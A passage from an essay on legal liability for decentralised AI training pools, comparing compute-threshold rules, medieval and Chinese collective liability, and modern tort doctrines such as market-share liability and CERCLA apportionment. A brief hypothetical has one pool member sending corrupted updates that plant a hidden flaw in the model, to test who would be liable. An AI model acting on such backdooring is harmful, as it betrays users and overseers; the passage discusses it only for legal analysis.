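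The phrase about working together covers the imagined pool of 1,000 holders. It would also cover three holders with eight chips each, because together they exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The phrase applies even if nobody owns or directs the whole pool, and even if the connections are slow.

The bandwidth condition is less clear. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no home connection is that fast. But the definition is based on the total bandwidth between machines. If 1,000 homes each upload 60 megabits per second, their total is 60 gigabits per second, so by that measure the pool would exceed this limit too.

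Holders would have nothing to register until they joined a pool. MIRI concedes that this makes the rule hard to enforce, because the owner of a small cluster could deny having taken part in anything larger. MIRI has since added a memory limit to make secret pools harder to form.

The treaty's duties would fall on governments, which would have to find the clusters, bring them into declared facilities and make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales and detect new clusters. According to the treaty's notes, published at If Anyone Builds It, private owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Each country would presumably need its own law to punish a holder who refused.

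The table applies the three state laws to the enlarged pool of 10,000 holders and the other rules to the pool of 1,000.

| Rule | What it counts | Responsible party | Result for the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk threshold | All compute behind one model | Usually the coordinator, or the consortium | Twice the threshold; responsibility unclear if nobody coordinates |
| EU one-third rule | Compute added to an existing model | Whoever modifies the model | Exceeds the limit for DeepSeek-V3 in a day and a half |
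| California SB 53 | Compute behind the model, and compute the person used | A person who trains the model or initiates training | Coordinator probably covered; individual contributors not |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | The same, but a group can be a person | Coordinator and group probably covered; fines doubtful |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compute behind the model | A person or group that trains the model or initiates training | Coordinator covered, group probably, and perhaps every contributor |
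| Executive Order 14110, hardware (revoked) | Chips in one data centre | Owner of the cluster | Nobody covered |
| MIRI's draft treaty, hardware | Chips that work together | Governments, which must find and monitor the cluster | 500 times the limit |

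## How did earlier legal systems make groups answer for their members?

New York and Illinois have written laws under which a group can count as a person, but those laws do not explain how a state would collect a fine from the group's members. Medieval kings, Chinese officials and Roman courts faced an older form of this problem. They often could not find or punish a wrongdoer, so they held the people who lived or worked with him responsible.

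### English frankpledge

Under frankpledge, men in medieval England had to stand surety for one another. The name first appears in a legal text of 1114–1118, and historians disagree about how much of the system is older than the Norman Conquest. In much of the country the unit was the tithing, a group of about ten or twelve men under a leader called the chief pledge. Every male aged twelve or over, free or unfree, had to belong to a tithing unless he was exempt. In parts of the south and west, a whole village formed a single tithing.

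A tithing's main duty was to produce any member who faced a criminal charge. If he did not appear in court, the others paid a fine but did not suffer his punishment, which for killing or theft could be hanging. In the system's final form, they could avoid the fine by swearing that they had not helped him escape.

The village had a separate duty to make sure the men living there were in tithings. When a suspect disappeared, the king's judges asked whether he had belonged to one. If he had, his tithing paid, and if not, the whole village did. An unenrolled man was therefore a risk to all his neighbours. *Maitland and the Criminal Law in the Age of Bracton* (Summerson, 1996) describes the principles behind local law enforcement as "publicity and exclusion". Villagers shouted and blew horns when they discovered a crime, then repeated the accusation in one local court after another until the whole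 county knew the suspect's name. They enrolled newcomers who meant to stay and tried to keep other strangers out.

Twice a year the sheriff, the king's officer in the county, held a court called the "view of frankpledge" to check that everyone was in a tithing. In theory every member had to attend, but usually only the chief pledges came, often with money to excuse the rest. The chief pledges also had to report offences, so the duty to produce suspects grew into a duty to inform on neighbours. Many lords held this court themselves and kept the income.

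Knights, clergy and freeholders did not have to join a tithing. A freeholder's land served the same purpose, since he could lose it if he ran away. The head of a household answered for his servants, and husbands had to produce their wives in court. Most of the men left in tithings were unfree, and their lord or his steward decided which tithing they joined. The existing members had little say, though a chief pledge might pay the lord a few pence to move a man, presumably a troublemaker, to another tithing.

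The judges enforced these rules regularly, but every fine for a missing suspect meant that his neighbours had failed to produce him. Royal judges visiting Gloucestershire began proceedings to outlaw 129 people for homicide in 1221 and 102 in 1248. The legal historian F. W. Maitland thought medieval criminal law very inefficient because so few criminals were punished. Summerson objects that hangings are the wrong measure. Suspects could easily escape into the woods and heaths around villages, and a community that drove out a known offender and kept him away had achieved much of what it wanted. This is a fair defence of the system as protection for one village, but the next village might still have to deal with him.

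Fines also brought in money, which gave officials a reason to find fault. *52 Hen 3 ch23*, a statute of Henry III, stopped travelling judges from fining a village just because some of its males over twelve had missed an inquiry into a robbery or fire, as long as enough had come. Everyone still had to attend inquiries into deaths unless they had a good excuse. Officials found other ways to charge villagers. At Fosdike, a criminal took refuge in the church, and the villagers had to guard it until the coroner arrived. The coroner refused to come unless they paid him, so they stood guard for forty days.

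Frankpledge never covered the whole country. Men from Shropshire told the judges in the thirteenth century that nobody there was in a tithing, and the system probably never became established in the far north. Elsewhere it declined from the fourteenth century, as royal government took over more of its work, lords treated the view of frankpledge as a source of fees, and people moved around more, especially after the Black Death. Local constables, many of them former chief pledges, carried on some of its duties under the justices of the peace.

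### The hundred's liability for robbery and riot

A tithing paid when a suspect was missing, but under *The Statute of Winchester*, which Edward I issued in 1285, a whole hundred (a subdivision of a county) paid when a robbery went unsolved. According to the statute's opening, jurors preferred to let crimes against strangers go unpunished because many of the offenders were local people. The king therefore gave residents a financial reason to speak up. If they did not settle the matter or produce the robbers within forty days, they owed the victim his losses. If the robbery happened on the boundary between two hundreds, both were liable.

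Edward delayed the penalty until the following Easter, because many people thought it very harsh and he wanted to see whether robberies would stop without it. He also gave residents ways to protect themselves. Walled towns had to shut their gates at night, and watchmen could hold a passing stranger until morning. Anyone who lodged a guest on the edge of a town had to answer for him. Each hundred chose two constables, who reported failures to the king's judges. Landowners had to clear the undergrowth for 200 feet on both sides of the main roads. If a lord left cover for robbers, liability for robberies there fell on him, the one person who could have removed the danger.

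People became liable by living in a hundred, without enrolling, and the obvious way to avoid paying was to catch the robber. The hundred had no common fund, so a victim would pick two or three wealthy residents and sue them for the whole amount. This was an especially severe form of joint and several liability, because the residents who paid could not recover anything from their neighbours. In the imagined pool, one holder would pay the full $10 million and the other 999 would owe him nothing. Parliament corrected this under Elizabeth I by spreading the cost over all the inhabitants through a local tax.

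Powerful people could also avoid paying by obtaining a royal exemption, which raised the cost for everyone else. The village of Houghton once had to pay 100 shillings because a prisoner had escaped. The prior of Dunstable, who owned land there, claimed that a royal charter excused him from his 20-shilling share, so his neighbours had to pay it.

The liability for robbery lasted for centuries, and Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, cites Blackstone's eighteenth-century account of it. Liability for riots lasted even longer. Until 1886, local residents were directly responsible for compensating the owners of property that rioters had damaged. The Riot (Damages) Act of that year moved the cost to the fund that paid for the local police, and its 2016 replacement, the Riot Compensation Act, kept the same basic arrangement. The law is now a way to share the loss. Residents still contribute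 through local taxes, but they no longer have to pursue offenders because paid police do the work that the hundred once did.

Some prosecutors have tried to make a crowd answer for a riot more directly, as Dillbary and Miceli describe in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*. After protests at President Trump's inauguration in January 2017, police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and medics, and prosecutors tried to hold dozens of them criminally responsible for damage that a handful had done. After several acquittals and mistrials, prosecutors dropped the remaining charges in 2018. Riot compensation avoids the difficulty of proving what any particular person did, because the claimant only has to show where the damage happened.

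### Chinese baojia

The baojia system divided Chinese households into small groups that had to keep order among themselves. The minister Wang Anshi introduced it during his reforms of 1069–1076, partly so that the government could rely less on hired soldiers. His basic unit had ten families. In 1548 the Ming dynasty issued central rules for baojia, though local officials could decide whether to use them. Each group of ten families had a placard that passed from one family to the next, and whoever held it served as captain.

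The Qing dynasty extended the system to all of China. Ten households formed a *pai*, ten *pai* formed a *jia*, and ten *jia* formed a *bao* of 1,000 households, the same as the number of holders in the imagined pool. Officials kept registers of households and expected neighbours to report crimes and suspicious strangers. One stated purpose was to make people responsible for each other.

Collective liability in its harshest form, *lianzuo*, extended punishment to people connected with the offender. The Japanese-backed government of Manchukuo, in north-eastern China, adopted this rule in 1933. If one family committed a crime, all ten families in its *pai* were punished, so a family could best protect itself by watching the other nine and reporting crimes early.

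Historians doubt that baojia achieved much under the Qing. Ju Dongzu judged it "on the whole ineffective" and little more than a formality for several centuries. The system's groups of exactly ten or a hundred households rarely matched how people lived. Some villages in the north-east had only three houses, and under the Ming a group of "ten" might have had four families or thirteen. When officials later used the system to collect taxes, abuses and local unrest followed. The central government also had little reason to inspect a village that paid its taxes and caused no trouble, so a register could be badly out of date without consequences.

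Governments still kept reviving the idea. Chiang Kai-shek's government brought it back in the twentieth century but struggled to find capable unpaid captains. Manchukuo replaced its version with more direct control in 1937. Japan's colonial government in Taiwan had more success using an adapted system to keep order. Similar rules produced little more than paperwork under one government and real control under another, so the rules alone cannot explain the results.

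During the Chinese boycott of Japanese goods in 1919, students voluntarily formed groups of ten whose members swore not to buy Japanese products and to hold the other nine to the same promise. They planned to combine these into groups of a hundred and then a thousand. The groups of ten played an important part in the boycott, but no group of a thousand ever functioned.

### One person who answers for a Roman household

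Roman law often made one member of a group answer for the rest, which avoided the problem of collecting from the whole group. Under noxal liability, which Miceli describes, the head of a household was responsible for thefts, injuries and similar wrongs that his sons or slaves committed. He could pay the damages or hand the offender over to the victim. If a slave worth 60 coins had caused 100 coins of damage, the owner would lose only 60 by surrendering him. An owner who had taken part in the wrong usually lost this choice and had to pay in full.

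Another rule made a householder pay if something thrown or poured out of the building hit a passer-by, even if someone else had done it without his knowledge. The victim could see which house it had come from but probably not who was responsible. Ship's captains, innkeepers and stable owners were similarly liable for harm or fraud by their employees. Miceli reports two practical reasons for these rules. Fault was hard to prove, and the person in charge was more likely than a worker to have enough money to pay.

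The right of surrender depended on slavery and on a father's legal power over his sons, so it could not continue without them. A modern employer cannot settle a claim by handing over an employee. The idea of suing whoever is in charge has lasted much longer, and scholars often compare the Roman rules on innkeepers and captains with an employer's liability today.

A coordinator's position is much like the Roman householder's. Someone harmed by a pool's model may be able to find out who released it, but has almost no chance of tracing the harm to one machine's contribution. The comparison is weaker on control, because a householder had legal power over the people under his roof, while a coordinator can usually only expel a contributor.

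### Did members really watch each other?

Economists often explain these systems by mutual monitoring, since people who will have to pay for a colleague's misconduct have a reason to prevent it. Ancient Greece is a good test of this explanation because Greek cities gave most public tasks to boards of officials and often threatened to fine the whole board.

Rubinstein, in *Individual and Collective Liabilities of Boards of Officials*, studied inscriptions from Greek cities other than Athens and found 96 clauses that seem to penalise entire boards. Eighty of them punished a failure to act, and the other 16 punished a wrong that somebody had actively committed. The most common offence, with 29 clauses, was failing to collect money owed, a task that officials disliked because it made them enemies. When a board neglects a shared duty, every member has failed, so nobody needs to identify a culprit.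 Much of this was therefore liability for one's own inaction.

In the city of Teos in the second century BC, treasurers who did not lend out a fund as instructed, or did not pay the teachers, each owed a fixed fine of 2,000 drachmas. The fine doubled for any treasurer who was prosecuted and lost.

Rubinstein thinks that collective fines encouraged officials to monitor each other. An official who went alone to collect a debt might accept half the sum as a bribe and tell his colleagues that he had failed. If they would all have to pay for the failure, they had good reason to go with him. She also considers that friends and relatives on a board might instead protect each other. That danger was considerable when a city punished only members whose guilt it could prove, because the whole board could then escape by keeping quiet. However, the inscriptions record what cities threatened to do and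 contain much less information about how officials behaved.

The case for monitoring is weaker in Athens itself. Athenian officials probably had individual hearings, so an innocent member could have escaped a collective fine. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* (Lanni 2017) finds that monitoring explains the penalties on boards but few of the city's other collective punishments. These were fairly rare, and most aimed to deter the offender directly. A man might hesitate to commit a crime if his children would lose their civic rights too, even if they couldn't stop him. Jones, a classicist at Oxford, notes that several scholars of these penalties, including Lanni and Rubinstein, have borrowed their approach from modern law and economics, and the Greeks may have thought about the penalties differently.

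The boards were also unusually well suited to monitoring, because their members worked together on a common task for a fixed term and the city inspected their accounts. Ten families grouped together on a Qing register might have had little else in common.

### How a pool differs

The table compares these groups with an open pool, which anyone with suitable hardware can join.

| Group | How people joined | How they could leave | Who had to answer |
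|---|---|---|---|
| Tithing | A lord or his steward placed them in it | By moving away, or if the lord moved them | The chief pledge attended court, and the members shared the fine |
| Hundred | By living there | By moving away | Any wealthy resident whom the victim sued, and later all residents |
| Baojia group | By living there | By moving away | The captain, and under *lianzuo* every family |
| Roman household | Mostly by birth or enslavement | If the head freed or surrendered them | The head of the household |
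| Greek board | By taking office | At the end of the term | Usually every member |
| Open pool | By connecting a machine | At any time | The coordinator, if there is one |

Members of most of the older groups lost a lot by leaving. A villager who ran away gave up his home and his living, and arrived elsewhere as a stranger under suspicion. A holder who leaves a compute pool gives up some future rewards but keeps his hardware, and in a pool like Covenant-72B's he may be able to rejoin under another name. The hundred also had to act within forty days of a robbery, while most of its residents were still there, whereas a model might cause harm years after its training ended, when the pool no longer exists.

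Neighbours in a medieval village also knew a lot about each other without trying, because they worked in the same fields and could notice a stranger or a stolen cow. A pool can check its members' calculations, as Covenant-72B's validator did, and find useless contributions. But the check can't show who sent a contribution or what the sender plans to do with the finished model. A holder liable for the other members would have few ways to learn whether they were dangerous.

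The Greek fines for inaction would require less of a pool member. If a law required every pool to register its training run in advance, any member could check whether the pool had done so, and a court would not have to decide which member had caused the failure. The authorities would still need the members' names to fine anyone.

In the older systems, somebody local usually knew the members' names. The chief pledge knew his tithing, and the captain of a baojia group lived among the families he reported on. Pluralis Research was in a similar position in its own training run, because it admitted every machine and kept a record of them. If a company like this admitted a machine without identifying the owner, it could be held liable for that machine, just as a medieval village paid for a man it had failed to enrol. A pool with no organiser has nobody in this position, and the holders have probably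 never met.

Pools look more promising than medieval tithings in one respect, which is that their members own more. Tithings consisted mostly of men who were well known but owned little, and the law exempted freeholders because their land was enough security. A holder in the imagined pool, with about $250,000 of hardware, resembles the freeholder. A court that knew the holder's name and had power over the holder's property could pursue them directly, and would have less need for a group to vouch for them. But if holders are pseudonymous and spread across many countries, the court may not know their names or have power over their property.

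The few members with public names would then be in the position of the wealthy residents of a hundred. If all the sponsors of INTELLECT-1 were jointly liable for some harm, a claimant would probably sue Hugging Face first, and Hugging Face would struggle to recover anything from sponsors known only by their online handles. If New York also extended its universities' exemption from the RAISE Act to cover joint liability, the remaining members would have to pay the universities' share, as the villagers of Houghton did for the prior.

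## How does modern law divide liability among many contributors to one harm?

A modern defendant who pays for harm that several people caused can usually recover some of the money from the others, if he can find them and they have money. A resident of a medieval hundred who paid for a robbery could not, at first, recover anything from his neighbours. Courts and legislatures have had to decide who bears the loss when some of the wrongdoers are bankrupt or missing, and how to help a victim who knows that someone in a group injured him but cannot say who.

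### Joint and several liability with contribution

American courts often start from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted its rule on shared harm in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). When people acting independently cause harm that a court has a reasonable basis for dividing, each is liable only for his own part. For example, if two farmers' cows eat a neighbour's crop, a judge can divide the damage by the number of cows each farmer owns. When they cause a single harm that cannot be divided, such as the death of a pedestrian when two careless drivers collide, each is liable for the whole.

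Contribution is the right of a defendant who has paid the victim to recover from the other wrongdoers. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager injured in a race sued the organisers, who wanted his parents to share the blame. California's highest court kept the rule that each wrongdoer is liable to the victim for the whole loss, but it let a defendant who had paid recover from the others in proportion to their fault.

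Many states have since limited the victim's right to collect everything from one defendant. California's voters decided in 1986 that each defendant would pay only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering, though each can still be held liable for the full economic loss. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole amount only if it bears more than half the responsibility, so a firm that supplied 5 percent of a pool's compute would probably pay only its own share.

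The harm a pooled model causes is hard to divide because averaging merges all the holders' work into one set of parameters. But a holder might deny having caused the harm at all, since the others could have finished the run without it. They would have needed about a day and a half longer without a firm that had 5 percent of the imagined pool's compute, and about 40 minutes longer without one ordinary holder. The third edition of the *Restatement* lets a court treat many small contributions as causes if together they were enough to do the harm, even when no single one was necessary. It also excuses people whose contributions were trivial, and a judge could well decide that a contribution that saved 40 minutes was trivial.

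### Common plans and partnerships

A claimant can avoid arguments about individual contributions by proving that the holders acted in concert. The California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) sets out the *Restatement*'s test. A person is liable for someone else's wrong if the two committed it as part of a common plan, if the person knew the other was breaching a duty and gave substantial help or encouragement, or if the person gave substantial help and their own conduct was also a breach. A tacit understanding can be enough, so someone who joins an illegal drag race may have to pay for a crash that another driver causes.

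Liability for concerted action requires a shared plan that includes wrongdoing. In *Sindell*, the court found no concerted action among drug companies that had used the same formula and relied on each other's safety tests, because companies in most industries imitate one another. Members of a pool have agreed on much more than those companies had, but training a model together is generally lawful, so a claimant would need to show that the holders agreed to something wrongful, such as skipping a legally required safety test. A holder who learned that the coordinator had skipped the test and left their machines running might be liable for giving substantial help. Someone who installed the software for the rewards and didn't know about the skipped test probably would not be liable.

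Partnership law can make members liable even if they never planned to do wrong. Most American states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act. Under the Act, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they did not intend to form a partnership. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts, including damages for wrongs that another partner commits in the ordinary course of business. A creditor must normally try to collect from the partnership's property first.

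A person who receives a share of a business's profits is presumed to be a partner, unless the money is rent, wages or payment for services. Holders who earn a fixed fee per hour of computing therefore look like suppliers, but they would look more like partners if they jointly owned the finished model and shared its income. Claimants have used a similar argument against members of blockchain organisations.

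### When nobody knows who caused the injury

*Summers v. Tice*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1948, arose from a quail hunt. A bird flew up between Charles Summers and his two companions, both companions fired in his direction from 75 yards away, and a pellet struck him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun the pellet came from. Both companions had been negligent, and both would have escaped liability if Summers had to identify the right gun. The court therefore held each companion liable for all of Summers's damages unless that companion could prove that the shot was not his, a rule lawyers call alternative liability.

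The California Supreme Court had already shifted part of the burden of explanation to defendants in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a pain near his shoulder and later developed paralysis there. He had been unconscious and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court required everyone who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have injured him, to explain what they had done. It expected that some might clear themselves at trial, and it limited its decision to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious during treatment. Miceli points out that the people in an operating room, unlike the two hunters, presumably know who is responsible.

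These two cases would be more useful after sabotage than after an ordinary training run. Suppose one unknown holder sends corrupted updates that plant a hidden flaw in the model. The victim knows that one of 1,000 holders sent them, but the other 999 may have done nothing wrong, whereas both hunters had been careless. *Ybarra* gives the victim a better argument against the coordinator, who controlled which updates entered the model and may have kept records of who sent them. A court would still have to extend the decision well beyond hospitals.

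### Market-share liability

Judith Sindell had surgery for a bladder tumour, which she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and a generation later she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. She sued eleven companies, five of which were involved in the appeal. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the hunters' rule in its original form, because Summers had sued everyone who could have shot him, while the company that made the pills might not be in court.

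The judges also refused to hold the whole industry jointly responsible. A federal court had accepted that theory in *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a case about 13 children injured by blasting caps. The six defendants made up almost the entire American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. But the *Hall* court warned that the theory might be unreasonable for a decentralised industry of countless small producers, which is much like an open compute pool.

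The judges in *Sindell* created a new rule instead. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that harmed the claimant. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. Over many lawsuits, a company with 10 percent of the market would pay roughly 10 percent of all the damages, which is about the share its own pills had caused. Three judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay someone it had very probably never harmed.

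Two later decisions limited what victims could collect. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that 10 percent of the market was not a substantial share, so the claimant could not use the rule against Squibb alone. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the same court held that each company owes only its own percentage, so the victim bears the shares of companies that are bankrupt or absent. The court rejected the claimant's proposal to enlarge the remaining companies' shares to cover the gap, because companies would then pay for harm that their products had not caused.

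A holder's share of the compute resembles a market share and would be easier to measure if the coordinator had kept good records. However, the court used market shares because it did not know whose product had injured Sindell, whereas everyone in a pool contributed to the same product. A pool may also cause only one disaster, in which case any unfairness could not average out over many lawsuits.

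### Hazardous waste and very small contributors

American hazardous waste law has often dealt with large groups of contributors, some of them tiny. Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA) in 1980 to make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. It applies to a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or operated it when the waste was disposed of, those who arranged for the disposal, and transporters who chose the site. The government does not have to prove that any of them were careless.

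A defendant who wants to pay less than the full cost must prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Miceli cites a warning that even a thimbleful of waste at a large site can expose its owner to enormous liability.

The *Burlington Northern* case involved a business that distributed farm chemicals in Arvin, California, on land it owned and a smaller plot it leased from two railway companies. Chemicals leaked into the soil for years, and by 1989 the business was insolvent. By 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million responding to the contamination, and they tried to recover the money from the railways and Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals.

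The trial judge calculated the railways' share from three figures. Their plot made up 19 percent of the site, and the business had leased it for 45 percent of its years in operation. He also found that the two chemicals needing a clean-up there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination:

0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.06

He then allowed for an error of up to 50 percent, which brought the railways' share to 9 percent, or $720,000 of $8 million. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this result although the surviving records were too incomplete for a precise calculation. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) calls the decision a stark shift away from joint and several liability and notes that the government had no one to pursue for a large "orphan share". Mugdan's *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* (2010) examines the equation.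 One weakness is that land area and years of tenancy are poor measures of how much chemical someone spilled.

Records from a training run could give a judge better figures than those. A holder could reasonably argue that a court willing to use land area to divide liability should also be willing to use FLOP. The government would reply that the judge in Arvin could at least tell spills on one plot from spills on another, but nobody can identify the part of a model that came from a particular machine. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

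The case also limited the liability of suppliers. Shell knew that some of its pesticide spilled during deliveries, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company "arranges" for disposal only if it intends the disposal. Justice Ginsburg dissented because Shell controlled the method of delivery and specified the equipment. A similar dispute could arise over a company that designs a pool's software and knows that some groups will use it dangerously.

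CERCLA lets small contributors resolve their liability through *de minimis* settlements. According to an Environmental Protection Agency memorandum (EPA 2013), the settlement must involve only a minor part of the clean-up costs, and the party's waste must have been minimal in both quantity and toxicity compared with the rest of the waste at the site. A similar rule for compute pools could deny such a settlement to a holder who lent only one machine but also supplied dangerous training data.

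Settling early protects a small contributor from contribution claims by other polluters. In *Dravo Corp. v. Zuber* (ELR, 1994), a federal appeals court held that such a settlement blocked a claim by a company that had not settled. The article *CERCLA Contribution Protection* concludes that Congress meant to punish parties that refused to settle, by leaving them with a disproportionate share of the liability. The EPA thinks it is usually pointless to pursue even smaller "*de micromis*" contributors, because verifying and collecting their payments costs far more than the payments are worth. Kornhauser and Revesz (1992), in *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund*, considered settlements with small contributors so important that their failure might lead the country to rethink its whole approach to hazardous waste.

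### The nuclear industry's shared layer

American nuclear operators commit in advance to share the cost of an accident. Since 2024, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, has required the operator of a large reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator of a large reactor contributes, currently up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer can provide about $15 billion.

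An operator contributes even if its own safety record is perfect and the accident happened at a competitor's plant. In return, the Act caps the industry's total liability, and Congress decides what to do about any loss above the cap. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. Private insurers covered the claims from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

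The arrangement relies on licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows who every operator is and can require each one to prove in advance that it could pay. Members of an open compute pool have no licence to lose, and many could leave before a bill arrived.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability rules, Directive 2024/2853, cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI systems, as a product, and its developer as a manufacturer. People can claim for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files caused by a defective product, without proving that anyone was careless. When two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and national law determines how the businesses then divide the cost.

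The directive does not cover companies' losses or damage to property used only for work. If a pool's model crashed a payment network and businesses lost $100 million in sales, the businesses would have to rely on other laws to recover the money. It is also unclear whether a person who merely lends a machine is a manufacturer. The coordinator fits that description much better, as does a company that sells a product containing the model.

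The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer pool that gives its model away could therefore escape liability. Charging users or, in most cases, taking their personal data in exchange would make the supply commercial. A pool that publishes only the model's parameters might also not qualify, because the directive describes open-source software as software whose source code people can freely use and modify. A business that builds a free model into a commercial product is not exempt. It would have to compensate victims itself and could not use the directive to recover the money from the volunteers.

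### A $100 million loss

Suppose the model trained by the 1,000-holder pool causes a loss of $100 million. The coordinator, which supplied no hardware, is insolvent. One solvent firm supplied 400 of the 8,000 H100s, or 5 percent of the compute, and the other 999 holders supplied equal shares of the rest. As in the earlier example, 400 of these small holders have vanished. Assume also that a court has found every holder legally responsible and measures each holder's share of responsibility by the compute it supplied. Establishing that legal responsibility would be the hardest part of a real case. The table ignores legal costs.

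| Rule | The 5 percent firm pays | An ordinary holder pays | The victim is left short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $5 million | $95,100 | $38 million |
| Joint and several; the firm pays and then recovers what it can | $43 million | $95,100 | nothing |
| Joint and several; missing shares spread over everyone who remains | $8.1 million | $153,500 | nothing |
| Market share; the firm is the only defendant | nothing | nothing | $100 million |
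| Market share; everyone who remains is a defendant | $5 million | $95,100 | $38 million |
| CERCLA; small holders settle for 1.5 times their share | $14.6 million | $142,600 | nothing |
| Nuclear model; ten pools and $20 million of insurance | $0.42 million | $7,900 | nothing |

Joint and several liability costs the firm far more than its share. The victim can demand the full $100 million from it, eight times what its chips cost. The firm can then claim $95,100 from each of the 599 remaining small holders, about $57 million in all, but it has to pursue all of them to collect it. If a court also makes those who remain cover the missing shares, the firm's cost falls to $8.1 million and theirs rises by more than half. The claimant in *Brown* wanted the same adjustment for market shares. Partners and people who acted in concert would also be jointly liable, so the second and third rows apply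 to them.

The table omits alternative liability because the doctrine does not fit the facts. Everyone knows which model did the damage, and the missing holders could not be brought to court. If a judge applied the doctrine anyway, each holder would owe the whole loss.

CERCLA produces the most varied results. If the court divides the harm by compute, as in *Burlington Northern*, the firm pays $5 million and the government bears the missing shares. If the court does not divide the harm, the firm may benefit from early settlements, because each one reduces what the firm still owes. The table's 50 percent premium is illustrative, but the EPA does charge premiums for final settlements.

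The nuclear model is cheapest for this pool's members because the members of nine other pools share the cost. Raising $80 million on top of the insurance would require a charge of about $1,040 per chip. Holders in the other pools might reasonably ask why they should pay for harm from an AI model they had nothing to do with.

The figures also depend on giving the coordinator no share of the blame. If a court held the coordinator half responsible, several liability would cost the firm only $2.5 million and an ordinary holder about $47,500. The victim would be $69 million short.

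### Exceeding a threshold when nobody is hurt

If the model harms no one, but the pool trained it without giving a notice or getting a permission that the law required, there is no loss to compensate or divide. Any penalty has to be based on an amount that the legislature set, such as the European maximum of €15 million.

Compute shares are less useful here. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations. The 5 percent firm performed only about a tenth of that number, and an ordinary holder about a five-hundredth. The pool reached 10^25 after about two weeks, halfway through the run, so a holder who left after ten days took part only while the run was below the threshold. Blaming whoever performed the operation that crossed it would make little sense, so the law has to specify who had to notify and when.

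The case for joint liability is also weaker for fines. In *Summers*, the court held both hunters liable because an innocent man would otherwise have gone without compensation. If a coordinator cannot pay its fine, the state loses revenue, but no injured person goes uncompensated. Making a solvent firm pay instead would punish it for someone else's breach, unless it had its own duty to check that the run was authorised.

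In *Sindell*, the California Supreme Court noted that a drug company does not escape liability just because it followed government standards. A pool that stayed below every threshold could likewise owe damages for a dangerous model. A holder can also break a threshold rule without causing harm. In many American states, a breach may help a victim prove negligence, but only if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm and the breach contributed to the injury. If the authorities would have approved the run anyway, the missing permission probably did not contribute to the injury.

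## When does group liability deter?

Group liability deters only if a member can reduce what he expects to pay by behaving differently, for example by watching the other members, reporting one of them or refusing to join. A court can divide a loss fairly among a thousand holders without giving any of them a reason to prevent it. Many group penalties do not meet the condition for deterrence, often for simple arithmetic reasons.

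### Members as monitors

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson made the modern case for group liability in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). Chapkovski, in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, quotes Levinson's central claim that an authority may punish members of a group who did nothing wrong simply because they are well placed to identify and control the people who did. The members find the offender themselves to avoid the penalty, which saves the authority that work. Miceli reports that Levinson counts an employer's liability for an employee as a special case of group liability, in which the group is two people joined by a contract. The employer pays the victim and can then discipline or dismiss the employee.

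Group penalties might also work without any policing. Chapkovski notes that a person who cares about his colleagues may behave better if they would suffer for his misconduct. Members also tend to know more about each other than an outside authority does, so a shared penalty may persuade one of them to name the offender.

Group lending is the usual modern example. Dillbary and Miceli describe how the Grameen Bank dealt with not knowing which villagers would repay a loan. Villagers formed their own small groups and applied together, and each borrower guaranteed the others' loans. They could turn away a neighbour they did not trust, and once he was in the group they could see how his business was doing and press him to pay. A holder in an open compute pool cannot choose, monitor or press the other holders, but a coordinator with as much control as Pluralis Research had is in much the same position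 as Levinson's employer.

According to Miceli, Levinson also sees some group liability as a form of insurance, in which people who create similar risks share the cost of accidents. This doesn't weaken deterrence if each person's premium matches the risk he creates. If everyone pays the same premium, members have less reason to be careful, so the insurer has to supervise them. An insurer of compute holders would therefore need to charge more for joining a dangerous run than a harmless one.

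### When is it worth punishing a whole group?

Miceli compares two ways of dealing with an offender who belongs to a known group but whose name nobody outside it knows. The authority can investigate and punish one person, or it can punish everyone. His model uses five quantities:

- n is the size of the smallest group that certainly contains the offender.
- p is the probability that an investigation picks out the right person.
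- c is the cost of the investigation, which rises with both p and n.
- B is the benefit to society of punishing the offender.
- k is the cost to society of punishing one innocent person.

If the investigation fails, the authority punishes one innocent person. If it punishes the whole group, it certainly reaches the offender, along with n − 1 people who did nothing. The net benefits are:

individual punishment = pB − (1 − p)k − c

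group punishment = B − (n − 1)k

Group punishment is better when the second line is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

(1 − p)B + c > (n − 2 + p)k

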